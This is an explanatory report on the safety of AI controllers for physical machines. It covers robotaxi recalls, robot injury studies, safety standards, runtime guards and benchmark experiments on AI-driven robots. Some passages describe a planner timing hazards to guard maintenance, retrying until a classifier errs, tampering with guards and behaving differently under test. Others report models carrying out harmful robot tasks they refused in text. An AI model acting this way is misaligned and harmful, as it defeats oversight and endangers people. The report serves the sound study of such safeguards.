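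Similar problems returned in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

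A software update can reach every car and still fail to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It said the corrected software had reached the fleet by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction.

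Shared faults change the distribution of harm even when the average stays the same. Suppose 4,488 drivers each meet a closed lane and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering it. Usually four or five will enter, and almost never will as many as fifty. If all the cars instead run one program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the closure, the expected number is the same, but either no car enters the lane or all 4,488 do. A program that drives a whole fleet controls far more actuators than a person who drives one car, so comparing the two does not hold the actuators fixed, as comparing single cars does.

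The crash statistics would have given little warning of these faults. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane fault in the November recall, and the main crash comparisons exclude freeways. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, so good results on city streets are weak evidence about how much harm mistakes would do at freeway speed. California's ban limited the energy available to a controller that regulators no longer trusted, and left the company to repair it.

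### Better control with ordinary goals

Evidence from city streets indicates that H(software, car) is well below H(person, car), in the notation used for the industrial plant. A more sophisticated controller can therefore make a powerful machine safer, which counts against any general claim that machines become more dangerous as they become more intelligent.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from planning. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, and Waymo's software can avoid all of these without planning better than a sober driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than this average does not by itself make a car safe. The recalls involved closed lanes, hand signals and school buses, all situations a driver has to interpret. People also enter closed lanes, and there is no human rate for comparison, so it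 is too early to conclude that the software is worse at this. But the statistics are stronger evidence of its attention and consistency than of its judgement in unusual situations.

These statistics provide even less evidence about a capable controller with a harmful goal. Like a taxi driver, Waymo's software has the goal of delivering a passenger without hitting anything. The ability to predict where a pedestrian will step helps a car avoid a collision, but would help it equally to cause one deliberately. A robotaxi fleet that pursues ordinary goals within fixed limits therefore does not test the argument of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares.

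### Injury rates after robots arrive

Warehouse robots take over some of the movement and lifting, but workers' bodies remain as vulnerable as before. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared robotic and traditional centres among more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at the robotic centres, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Non-severe injuries were 77% higher, according to Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries*.

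George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, which make people miss work, from non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties. Robots that carry shelves to a worker remove long walks and heavy lifting, but also the pauses that walking provided, so the worker repeats the same reach all day.

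Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse severe injuries are than non-severe ones. If a warehouse starts with equal numbers of each, robots prevent 40 severe injuries for every 77 non-severe ones they add. Total harm falls only if a severe injury is on average at least 1.9 times as bad as a non-severe one. That seems likely when comparing a broken hip with a sprained wrist, but less certain when comparing an injury that causes a short absence with a chronic shoulder problem.

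Simple comparisons of injury rates at Amazon's robotic and other sites conflict. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, cites a report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at other sites. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that led to time off work. These comparisons cover different years and may define injuries differently. A count that classed injuries leading to light duties as serious would include much of the increase that Burtch and his coauthors found in non-severe injuries. Robotic sites may also handle more parcels or set faster targets, in which case a raw comparison partly measures the pace of work.

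Factory robots have a more consistent record. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, related injuries at individual US workplaces to the number of robots in the surrounding commuting zone. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure, which EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) gives as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. In an earlier version, Gihleb and colleagues (2020) estimated the fall in injuries at 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing.

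The researchers also followed individual workers in Germany, where a one-standard-deviation change in exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. The most direct explanation is that robots do the heavy and dangerous tasks, so fewer people can be hurt doing them. That is compatible with the deaths Layne counted, because a robot can endanger the person who clears its jams while sparing many others from lifting and pressing. In the US results, areas with more robots had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems, harms that are not included in injury records.

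A European study of manufacturing by De Simone and colleagues found fewer injuries and deaths where companies used more robots. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* describes the benefit as limited to high-tech sectors and countries with strong worker protections. In *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, published by the robot industry's international federation (IFR), the researchers warn against extending the result to other kinds of automation. They argue that labour institutions help determine whether a company uses robots to make production safer or to intensify the work. A robot that brings shelves to a worker can make the job safer or more intense, depending on the hourly target the manager sets.

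## How safety standards limit reliance on a complex controller

Robotaxi statistics exist only because the cars have already driven hundreds of millions of miles among the public. But engineers who design a chemical plant or a weapon must decide how far they can trust its controller before it goes into operation. The main safety standards let them count on an ordinary controller for only a little of the protection and require other safeguards to provide the rest.

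### Four levels for guards

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades guards on four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they fail dangerously. A guard fails dangerously when it does not act on a demand, an occasion when it must act to prevent an accident. The standard measures these levels in two ways.

| Level | Rare demands: chance of failing on a demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
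|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

HSE sets the boundary between rare and frequent demands at one a year. A guard needed less often than that can break without anyone noticing, so the important figure is the chance that it is broken when needed. When demands are frequent, a broken guard soon leads to an accident, so the standard uses failures per hour instead.

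A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high, and covers everything the function needs, from the sensor to the power supply. For hardware that wears out, engineers can calculate a failure rate from records of similar parts. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, so the standard prescribes software development methods, which become stricter at higher levels.

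### Limited credit for ordinary control

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as oil refining and chemicals. It limits what designers may claim for the ordinary control system, which keeps temperature, pressure and flow at their targets. Unless they build that system to the standard's requirements, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If they also count on it to stop hazards that start elsewhere, they may not claim that it reduces the risk more than tenfold.

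HSE gives the same limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. If a designer claims a lower rate, the control system counts as a safety system and has to meet the requirements for one. HSE similarly assumes that an operator who has to act on a demand will typically fail one time in ten, and it accepts one in a hundred only where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

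Neither limit depends on how well the controller plans. An AI planner that stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous disturbances would receive the same credit as a fixed program that stopped nine in ten. The plant still gets the full benefit of the better planner, and the limits only stop the owner from buying a weaker guard because of a claim that may be wrong. They may still seem too strict, given how far Waymo's crash rates are below those of human drivers. Owners get no extra credit for improving the planner, and may spend money on guards when it would prevent more harm elsewhere.

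### A thousand times the demands

Suppose that the pressure in a vessel starts to rise dangerously about once a year. The control system corrects it nine times in ten, which is the most that IEC 61511 lets a designer claim, so the guard faces 0.1 demands a year. The guard is a separate pressure switch that closes the feed valve. It breaks at a rate of 0.01 a year, or once a century, and staff test it every year. A break at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the guard is broken when a demand comes is

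0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005

A guard that fails one in every 200 times it is needed is in SIL 2. If it is needed once every ten years on average, accidents happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years.

The owner then installs an erratic AI planner that drives the pressure too high 100 times a year. The switch works every time until it breaks, and then fails every time until someone repairs it. With a demand about every four days, a break leads to an accident within days, and the investigation finds the broken switch. Accidents therefore cannot happen more often than the switch breaks, which is 0.01 times a year. Multiplying as before gives 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 accidents a year, which is too high because it assumes the switch fails at random on one demand in 200.

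If the guard breaks at a rate λ and faces D demands a year, and staff test it every T years, the yearly accident rate is approximately

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

| Demands a year | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 270 years |
| 10 | 0.0090 | 110 years |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 100 years |

A thousand times as many demands on the guard raise the accident rate only about 20-fold. This supports putting safeguards around the machine's power, because a reliable guard makes the plant's safety much less sensitive to the quality of its planner. But a 20-fold rise is still serious, since a company with 100 such vessels would go from one accident every 20 years to one every year.

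The guard's grade also falls, although the switch itself hasn't changed. Because demands are now frequent, the standard grades the guard by failures per hour. Its rate of 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1 and narrowly misses SIL 2. More frequent testing would no longer help much. Testing every month instead of every year would reduce accidents by a factor of 12 if demands were rare, but by only about 11% with 100 demands a year, because a demand usually occurs after the switch breaks and before the next test. The owner would need a more reliable guard, or one that checks itself many times a day.

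### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling of 0.01 accidents a year holds only if the guard is independent of the controller, meaning that whatever makes the controller fail does not also make the guard fail. Suppose the planner and the guard share a pressure sensor that sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. When it sticks, the planner keeps filling the vessel and the guard does not react. This adds 0.02 accidents a year, 40 times the original rate of 0.0005. HSE therefore asks designers to consider shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff as well as shared parts, and suggests using different technologies for different guards.

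The guard must also be able to sense the hazard. A pressure switch does not react if the planner mixes two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas at normal pressure. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies when two situations look identical to the guard's sensors but an action is safe in only one of them. If the guard allows the action at most 1% of the time in the dangerous situation, it can allow it at most 1% of the time in the safe one. Improving the guard's software does not remove this limit, but a better sensor might.

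Another assumption is that the guard fails by breaking. An AI model that classifies each command as safe or dangerous can instead make a new mistake on any command. If it wrongly passes one dangerous command in 200, then 100 dangerous commands a year cause 0.5 accidents a year, the figure that was wrong for the pressure switch. Wan and colleagues show that retries make this much worse. If a guard wrongly passes 5% of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, a planner that tries another dangerous command after each refusal has a 40% chance of getting one through within 10 tries and a 92% chance within 50. The planner does not have to be hostile, because retrying after a refusal is normal for planning software.

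The suggested remedy is for the guard to use its own sensors to list the safe actions before it receives a proposal. If every action on that list is safe, the planner can make any number of proposals, and the owner can even replace it with a hostile one, without raising the calculated limit on the risk. The proof also requires that the fallback works and that the planner can reach the actuator only through the guard.

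The calculation also fails if the planner can find out when the guard is off. Suppose staff switch off the guard for eight hours on one day each year to service it. If demands occur at random, at an average rate of 0.1 a year, one would coincide with the service about once in 11,000 years. Now suppose the planner learns from experience, aims to maximize output and can read the maintenance schedule. It may learn that high pressure stops production on every day except the service day, and raise the pressure then. It would make only one demand a year, but always while the guard is off, so the plant could have an accident every year.

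Engineers can allow for such a planner by assuming the worst timing and counting every outage as an accident, or by shutting the plant during the service. A planner that can raise the guard's pressure setting or postpone its test is harder to allow for. The failure rate of 0.01 came from records of switches wearing out, which can't be used to estimate how often a planner would interfere with one.

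### Why testing cannot certify the planner

An owner might hope to avoid these problems by testing the planner until its reliability is beyond doubt. If failures happen at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million hours, the owner needs a run long enough that a planner with exactly that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

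*n* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

The test would take one machine about 3,400 years, and it would reach only the lower edge of SIL 3 for frequent demands. If the planner fails once during the test, the owner needs a longer run.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that testing takes too long to confirm that such software is reliable enough. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear on average. Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that developers of one program would have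 to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost 12-fold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and only another long run without failures can show that a repair has not done so.

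Some systems do need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite the rule that a critical aircraft system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Standards writers also accept that testing has limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

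Large fleets and fast computers have since made 30 million hours of testing easier to reach. Four thousand robotaxis that drive 20 hours a day accumulate that much in about a year, though they expose the public to the risk in the meantime. A simulator that runs 10,000 copies at ten times normal speed needs less than two weeks. But the calculation is valid only if the test conditions match those of later use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another, and a simulator may leave out the rare situations that matter most. Each retrained version of the planner also needs a new test. If the planner can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently when it is, the results do not show how it behaves in use, however long the test runs.

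Guards are much easier to test. About 600 simulated demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that a guard's design fails on fewer than one demand in 200, if the simulated demands resemble real ones. Engineers can run these tests in days because they do not have to wait for real emergencies. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a slow system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only about 16 days.

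This advantage depends on the guard being simple. An owner who uses a second large AI model to check the first has to supply it with 600 demands that represent everything it might encounter, which is far harder than raising the pressure in a pipe. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that replacing software with hardware leaves validation just as hard if the hardware has to do something equally complex.

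### Grading software by what it controls

The US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E grades software by the severity of the worst accident and by how much control the software has over the hardware. It does not use failure probabilities because, according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data.

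There are five categories of control. In the highest, "autonomous", no separate safeguard can be relied on to detect the problem and intervene before an accident. In the lowest, the software neither commands safety-significant hardware nor supplies information about it. A matrix combines the category with the severity to give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs. These two cells have the same severity:

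| Control | Severity | Index | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Catastrophic | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| Redundant: a separate person or system must complete the command, and several independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition | Catastrophic | 2 | The same without the analysis of code |

For example, software that can fire a missile by itself belongs in the first row. Software that prepares the firing command belongs in the second row if an operator must complete the command and independent interlocks can block it. The missile and the software's planning ability may be the same in both cases.

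The category between these two is "semi-autonomous", in which independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. For a catastrophic hazard, this category has the same index as full autonomy, so a developer who adds one guard must still do every check. For a hazard one step less severe, it relaxes the index from 1 to 2. This is stricter than the pressure-vessel calculation, where a single good guard made the quality of the planner matter much less.

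Complexity plays a small part in the categories, since the standard's description of autonomous software mentions complex systems with several interacting processors. But the matrix has no column for intelligence, so a fixed program and a neural network with the same control over the same missile would belong in the same cell. They differ in whether anyone can carry out the checks. An engineer can work out what a fixed program will do by reading its code, but can learn little about a neural network's behaviour that way, because it depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. If developers cannot complete the checks for index 1, the software's contribution to risk is rated high under the standard, and a senior official has to accept that risk. Often the most practical way to avoid this is to reduce what the software controls.

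The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk, from most to least effective. For the pressure vessel they might be:

1. Eliminate the hazard, for example by using a process that needs no pressure.
2. Change the design to make an accident less severe or less likely, for example with a smaller vessel.
3. Add a safety device, such as a relief valve.
4. Add a warning device, such as an alarm.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

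The standard advises against relying on the fifth method alone when someone could die or be permanently disabled. The methods at the top of the list, like most of Haddon's strategies, work regardless of what people do.

A better AI planner is hard to place in this ranking. Retraining the planner to overfill the vessel less often would rank second, above the relief valve, because it is a design change that makes an accident less likely. But a developer who cannot measure the planner's failure rate cannot show how much the retraining has reduced it. HSE favours simple over complex technology for safety measures, which is a good reason to prefer the relief valve when the developer can afford only one of the two.

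### A simple controller in reserve

Some machines need active control to stay safe, so a guard that cuts the power could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. A drone, for example, would fall. The simplex architecture addresses this problem by keeping a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one. Engineers originally developed it for trying out new controllers on dangerous equipment.

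Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe the three parts of the Simplex architecture in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller does less but behaves predictably. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to the safe controller before the machine reaches a state the safe controller couldn't recover from. It can switch back when the danger has passed.

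Consider a cart that approaches a wall at 2 metres a second. The safe controller only brakes, slowing the cart by 1 metre a second every second, so the cart needs

2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, the cart covers another 0.2 metres, so the monitor has to take over at least 2.2 metres from the wall. The AI planner can do whatever it likes beyond that distance, including things that nobody has tested. With brakes twice as strong, the distance falls to 1.2 metres. A better safe controller therefore gives the planner more freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use this effect in mobile robots. Their system has several safe controllers and recalculates the region in which they can recover as conditions change. It stayed safe when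 the researchers introduced faults deliberately.

Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both, the fallback prevented faults in the neural network from causing a failure. The network ran under its own operating system, while a separate, protected one handled the sensors and motors and ran the monitor and safe controller. The network's commands could therefore reach the motors only through software that the network did not control. Both operating systems ran on one chip, which saves space and weight but means that a power supply failure would stop the network, the monitor and the safe controller together. The experiments used networks that made mistakes, which is a weaker test than using a network that looks for gaps in the monitor.

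*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of a simplex design as limiting the complex controller's operational authority, because nobody can yet fully verify a realistic system that learns. The design does not make the controller itself trustworthy. It also differs from ordinary redundancy, where several copies of one AI model, or several models trained on similar data, may all misread the same scene. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that simplex designs reduce this danger by using different algorithms or sensors for the backup.

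The approach works best where engineers can calculate which states, such as positions and speeds, are safe. Like other filters on movement, it does not catch a bad decision that the robot carries out within the safe limits. These limits are also hard to set. If they are too tight, the planner can do little more than the safe controller would, and the owner has no reason to use AI. Taking over can also make things worse. In an example from the international guidance on AI in safety systems, a self-driving car slows down on black ice, and the human driver, who has not noticed the ice and doesn't understand why the car slowed, takes control.

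### Standards for AI in safety functions

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on deciding where AI can be used, but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on the safety function. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B developers use it only to build that system. At level C the AI is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly, and at level D the AI is separated well enough to have no effect. TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can check Class I with existing standards and Class II with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep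 learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

TR 5469 has no suitable methods for Class III technology at levels A, B and C. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, and the AI may keep learning while it runs, which is not allowed at the other levels. An owner can therefore use a planner that nobody can certify, as long as it cannot affect the guard. This is close to the earlier condition that the planner cannot expand its own authority.

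The erratic planner in the pressure-vessel example would not automatically qualify for level D. TR 5469 lists an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act as one example of level C, and this planner raises the number of demands from 0.1 to 100 a year. A designer who had graded the guard for frequent demands from the start could argue for level D, because further demands would then hardly raise the accident rate. That argument would fail if the planner could read the maintenance schedule and act on it. TR 5469 discusses reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well, but its example is a camera system that follows people to collect rewards for detecting them. That system neglects its task but does not interfere with a guard.

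ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will add requirements to the guidance in TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions. The third part gives examples. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows that the latest stage was the end of the comment period on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. The draft can still change before publication. For now, designers who want to put a neural network inside a guard have advice from TR 5469 but no finished general requirements to meet. If they keep the network outside and build a conventional guard, they can use standards that industry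 has applied for decades.

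## Experiments with AI models that control robots

A designer who keeps an AI planner outside the guard still needs to know how often the planner will send a dangerous command, because the guard must stop each one. Injury records can't yet provide this rate for robots that run on foundation models, so researchers estimate it by staging hazards, often in simulation. Some experiments test different models on the same robot. Others add a filter to a single model, or compare its text responses with its actions when it controls a robot.

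### How a model moves a robot

A general language model can direct a robot without any training in robotics. Given the instruction "put the mug in the sink" and a list of skills such as picking and placing, the model chooses the next skill, and conventional software turns the choice into joint movements. In a method called Code as Policies, the model writes a short program that calls the robot's sensing and movement functions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, compares the model in this role to a software engineer working in real time. Some recent models work directly from camera images. They output the point the gripper should move to, or the angle of each joint, and check new images before the next move.

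A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the motor commands itself. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, so that it learns which movements go with which images and instructions. Some VLAs divide movements into numbered steps and predict the numbers much as a language model predicts words. Others output a short stretch of continuous motion.

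These recordings show how to do a task but never when to decline one. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also cannot refuse in words, so *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as declining if its gripper stays within 3 centimetres of its starting point and touches nothing.

### How quickly models learn to use a robot

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little experience of robots tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Four had help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.1. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six, and the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. It also told its robot to walk at 1 metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than 5 metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. A person made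 the arithmetic mistake, but the robot would have carried out the same command from a model.

Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot by itself. Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the robot to Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model completed four tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that had not. It still could not push the ball back to the start. Anthropic was testing its own model, with three trials on one type of robot. The tasks mostly involved writing software for unfamiliar hardware rather than controlling delicate movements.

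*Project Pilot*, a drone test by Anthropic and Andon Labs, had a similar result. It tested 15 models in simulation on five sub-tasks of finding and following a person in an office. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat software written by people with AI help on four sub-tasks in at least one of its ten runs, but on average it did so on only three. It did poorly at building a map from video. On the real drone, it followed a person well but could not get from room to room, and it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

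These tests are relevant to how much authority a planner can gain. If a model can learn to use an unfamiliar robot in minutes, the difficulty of operating the hardware no longer limits its authority much, and the owner has to rely on controlling which machines the model can connect to.

### Same robot, different model

SafeAgentBench, an early test from 2024, gave language models dangerous household instructions to carry out in a simulator. Chang and colleagues point out that the instructions explicitly stated the harm, so the test could not measure whether a model would notice a danger in its surroundings. Many newer tests pair a harmless instruction with a dangerous scene.

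*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on written planning problems, with no robot or camera. In one problem, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The problem mentions the child but does not say that the table is off limits. A program checked each plan against fixed rules.

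On the 1,044 hardest tasks, larger models planned much better but avoided danger only slightly more often. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 27 percentage points in plans that achieved the goal, but only 4.5 points in plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked. The share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the product of the two rates. For two Llama models, with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the products are:

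- Small model: 0.005 × 0.414 ≈ 0.002
- Large model: 0.525 × 0.520 ≈ 0.27

About 27% of the large model's plans would therefore be workable and safe, and another 25% would be workable and dangerous. The small model produced hardly any of either kind, because almost none of its plans worked.

Factors other than a model's size also affect how safe its plans are. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks, but 81% of GPT-5's workable plans were safe, compared with 48% of Claude's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the companies publish too little about those methods to be sure. The researchers tested these models in November 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

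*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind test of how well models understand physical danger. It uses 319 written scenes, 287 videos and 164 images, and no robot moves during the tests. The scenes and videos are based on injury reports from US hospitals. Three leading models identified the likely injury in 92% of the written scenes on average. Smaller and faster models, the kind that can run on a robot itself, generally did worse. The researchers also gave models a robot's limits, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and asked them to point to objects it could handle safely. Even the best of the standard models broke the limits in more than a third of cases. After extra training on only 200 examples, one model broke them less often than any of the others, which suggests that the weakness is partly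 due to a lack of relevant training.

Stronger models may also make better use of safety advice. In *CAPSafe* (2026), written safety guidelines mainly helped these models. The best model completed 94% of its tasks, but every model's score fell considerably when only safe completions counted. Asking a model to review its own plan made the plan safer, but the model often completed fewer tasks.

Chang and colleagues tested models that controlled a simulated arm. They built 91 tabletop scenes in which completing a task would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. They gave three rewordings of each instruction to 12 general models and 8 VLAs. The table shows selected results as percentages of attempts. The last column gives the share of the same instructions that the model called risky when asked directly.

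| Model | Refused because of the danger | Failed | Caused harm | Called risky when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4 | 92.3 | 7.3 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 | 89.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| π0.5, a VLA, as released | 0 (never stayed still) | 81.0 | 19.0 | – |
| π0.5 after extra training | 0 (never stayed still) | 65.4 | 34.6 | – |

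Llama 4 Maverick caused little harm because it could hardly do the tasks. DeepSeek could do them and rarely refused, so it caused the most harm of all 20 models. Fable could also do them but usually declined. Harm can therefore rise as a model becomes more skilful, then fall if the model also learns when to refuse.

The two versions of π0.5 provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same arm and started from the same model. The extra training, which used only harmless scenes, made the VLA better at its tasks and nearly doubled the harm it caused. A version that *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) had trained for safety also never stayed still, and it caused harm in 20.9% of attempts.

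### Same model, with and without a filter

Many of the filters that correct a robot's movements use a control barrier function, which makes the robot slow down as it gets closer to an obstacle. In a simple version, *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *m* is the margin to keep clear and *k* is a constant that the engineer chooses:

permitted approach speed = *k* × (*d* − *m*)

With a margin of 2 centimetres and a *k* of 2 per second, an arm 10 centimetres from a glass may approach it at up to 16 centimetres a second, and an arm 3 centimetres away at up to 2. If the VLA commands a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command.

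*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a safety filter reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 66% to 27%. The share of attempts that succeeded without a collision rose from 29% to 50%. Overall task success was 63% without the filter and 61% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The filter still fell far short of the standard required of a conventional guard. It cut collisions from 54% to 13%, or by about three quarters, counting only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard. Even a guard at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, has to act on at least nine demands in ten. The moving hazards made the test hard, but people and pets in a home move too.

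Other tests help explain why filters fail:

- The filter may cover too little of the robot. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter for the robot's whole body that led to a third as many collisions as an earlier filter. Much of the benefit disappeared when the filter did not take account of the object in the robot's hand.
- The filter may misjudge where things are. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters worked more reliably with exact positions than with camera images. With images, collisions remained frequent in grabbing and wiping tasks.
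- The danger may be very brief. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a robot completed its task but pressed too hard for less than one control step.

A filter also has to let the robot touch the object it is meant to pick up. *VLPSA* describes failures in which the VLA reached for an object that the filter would not let it touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes that the filter read the VLA's attention, a measure of which parts of the image most influence its output, and stop treating the object with the most attention as an obstacle. This makes the filter less independent of the VLA. If the VLA mistakes a child's hand for the toy it should pick up, the filter may stop protecting the hand just as the robot reaches for it.

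### Same model, in text and in a robot

Developers train chatbots to refuse many dangerous requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested whether seven leading models would still refuse when they controlled a two-armed robot. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a lithium power bank in water, and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup.

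In text, the models refused 73% of requests for instructions. When they directed the robot's grippers from camera images in simulation, they refused 19% of the time. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

Poor vision explains some of this drop. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll. But the models refused no more often when the researchers listed the objects in the prompt. With the same list, models that only had to write a plan for the robot refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 cases, while those that controlled the simulated robot never refused.

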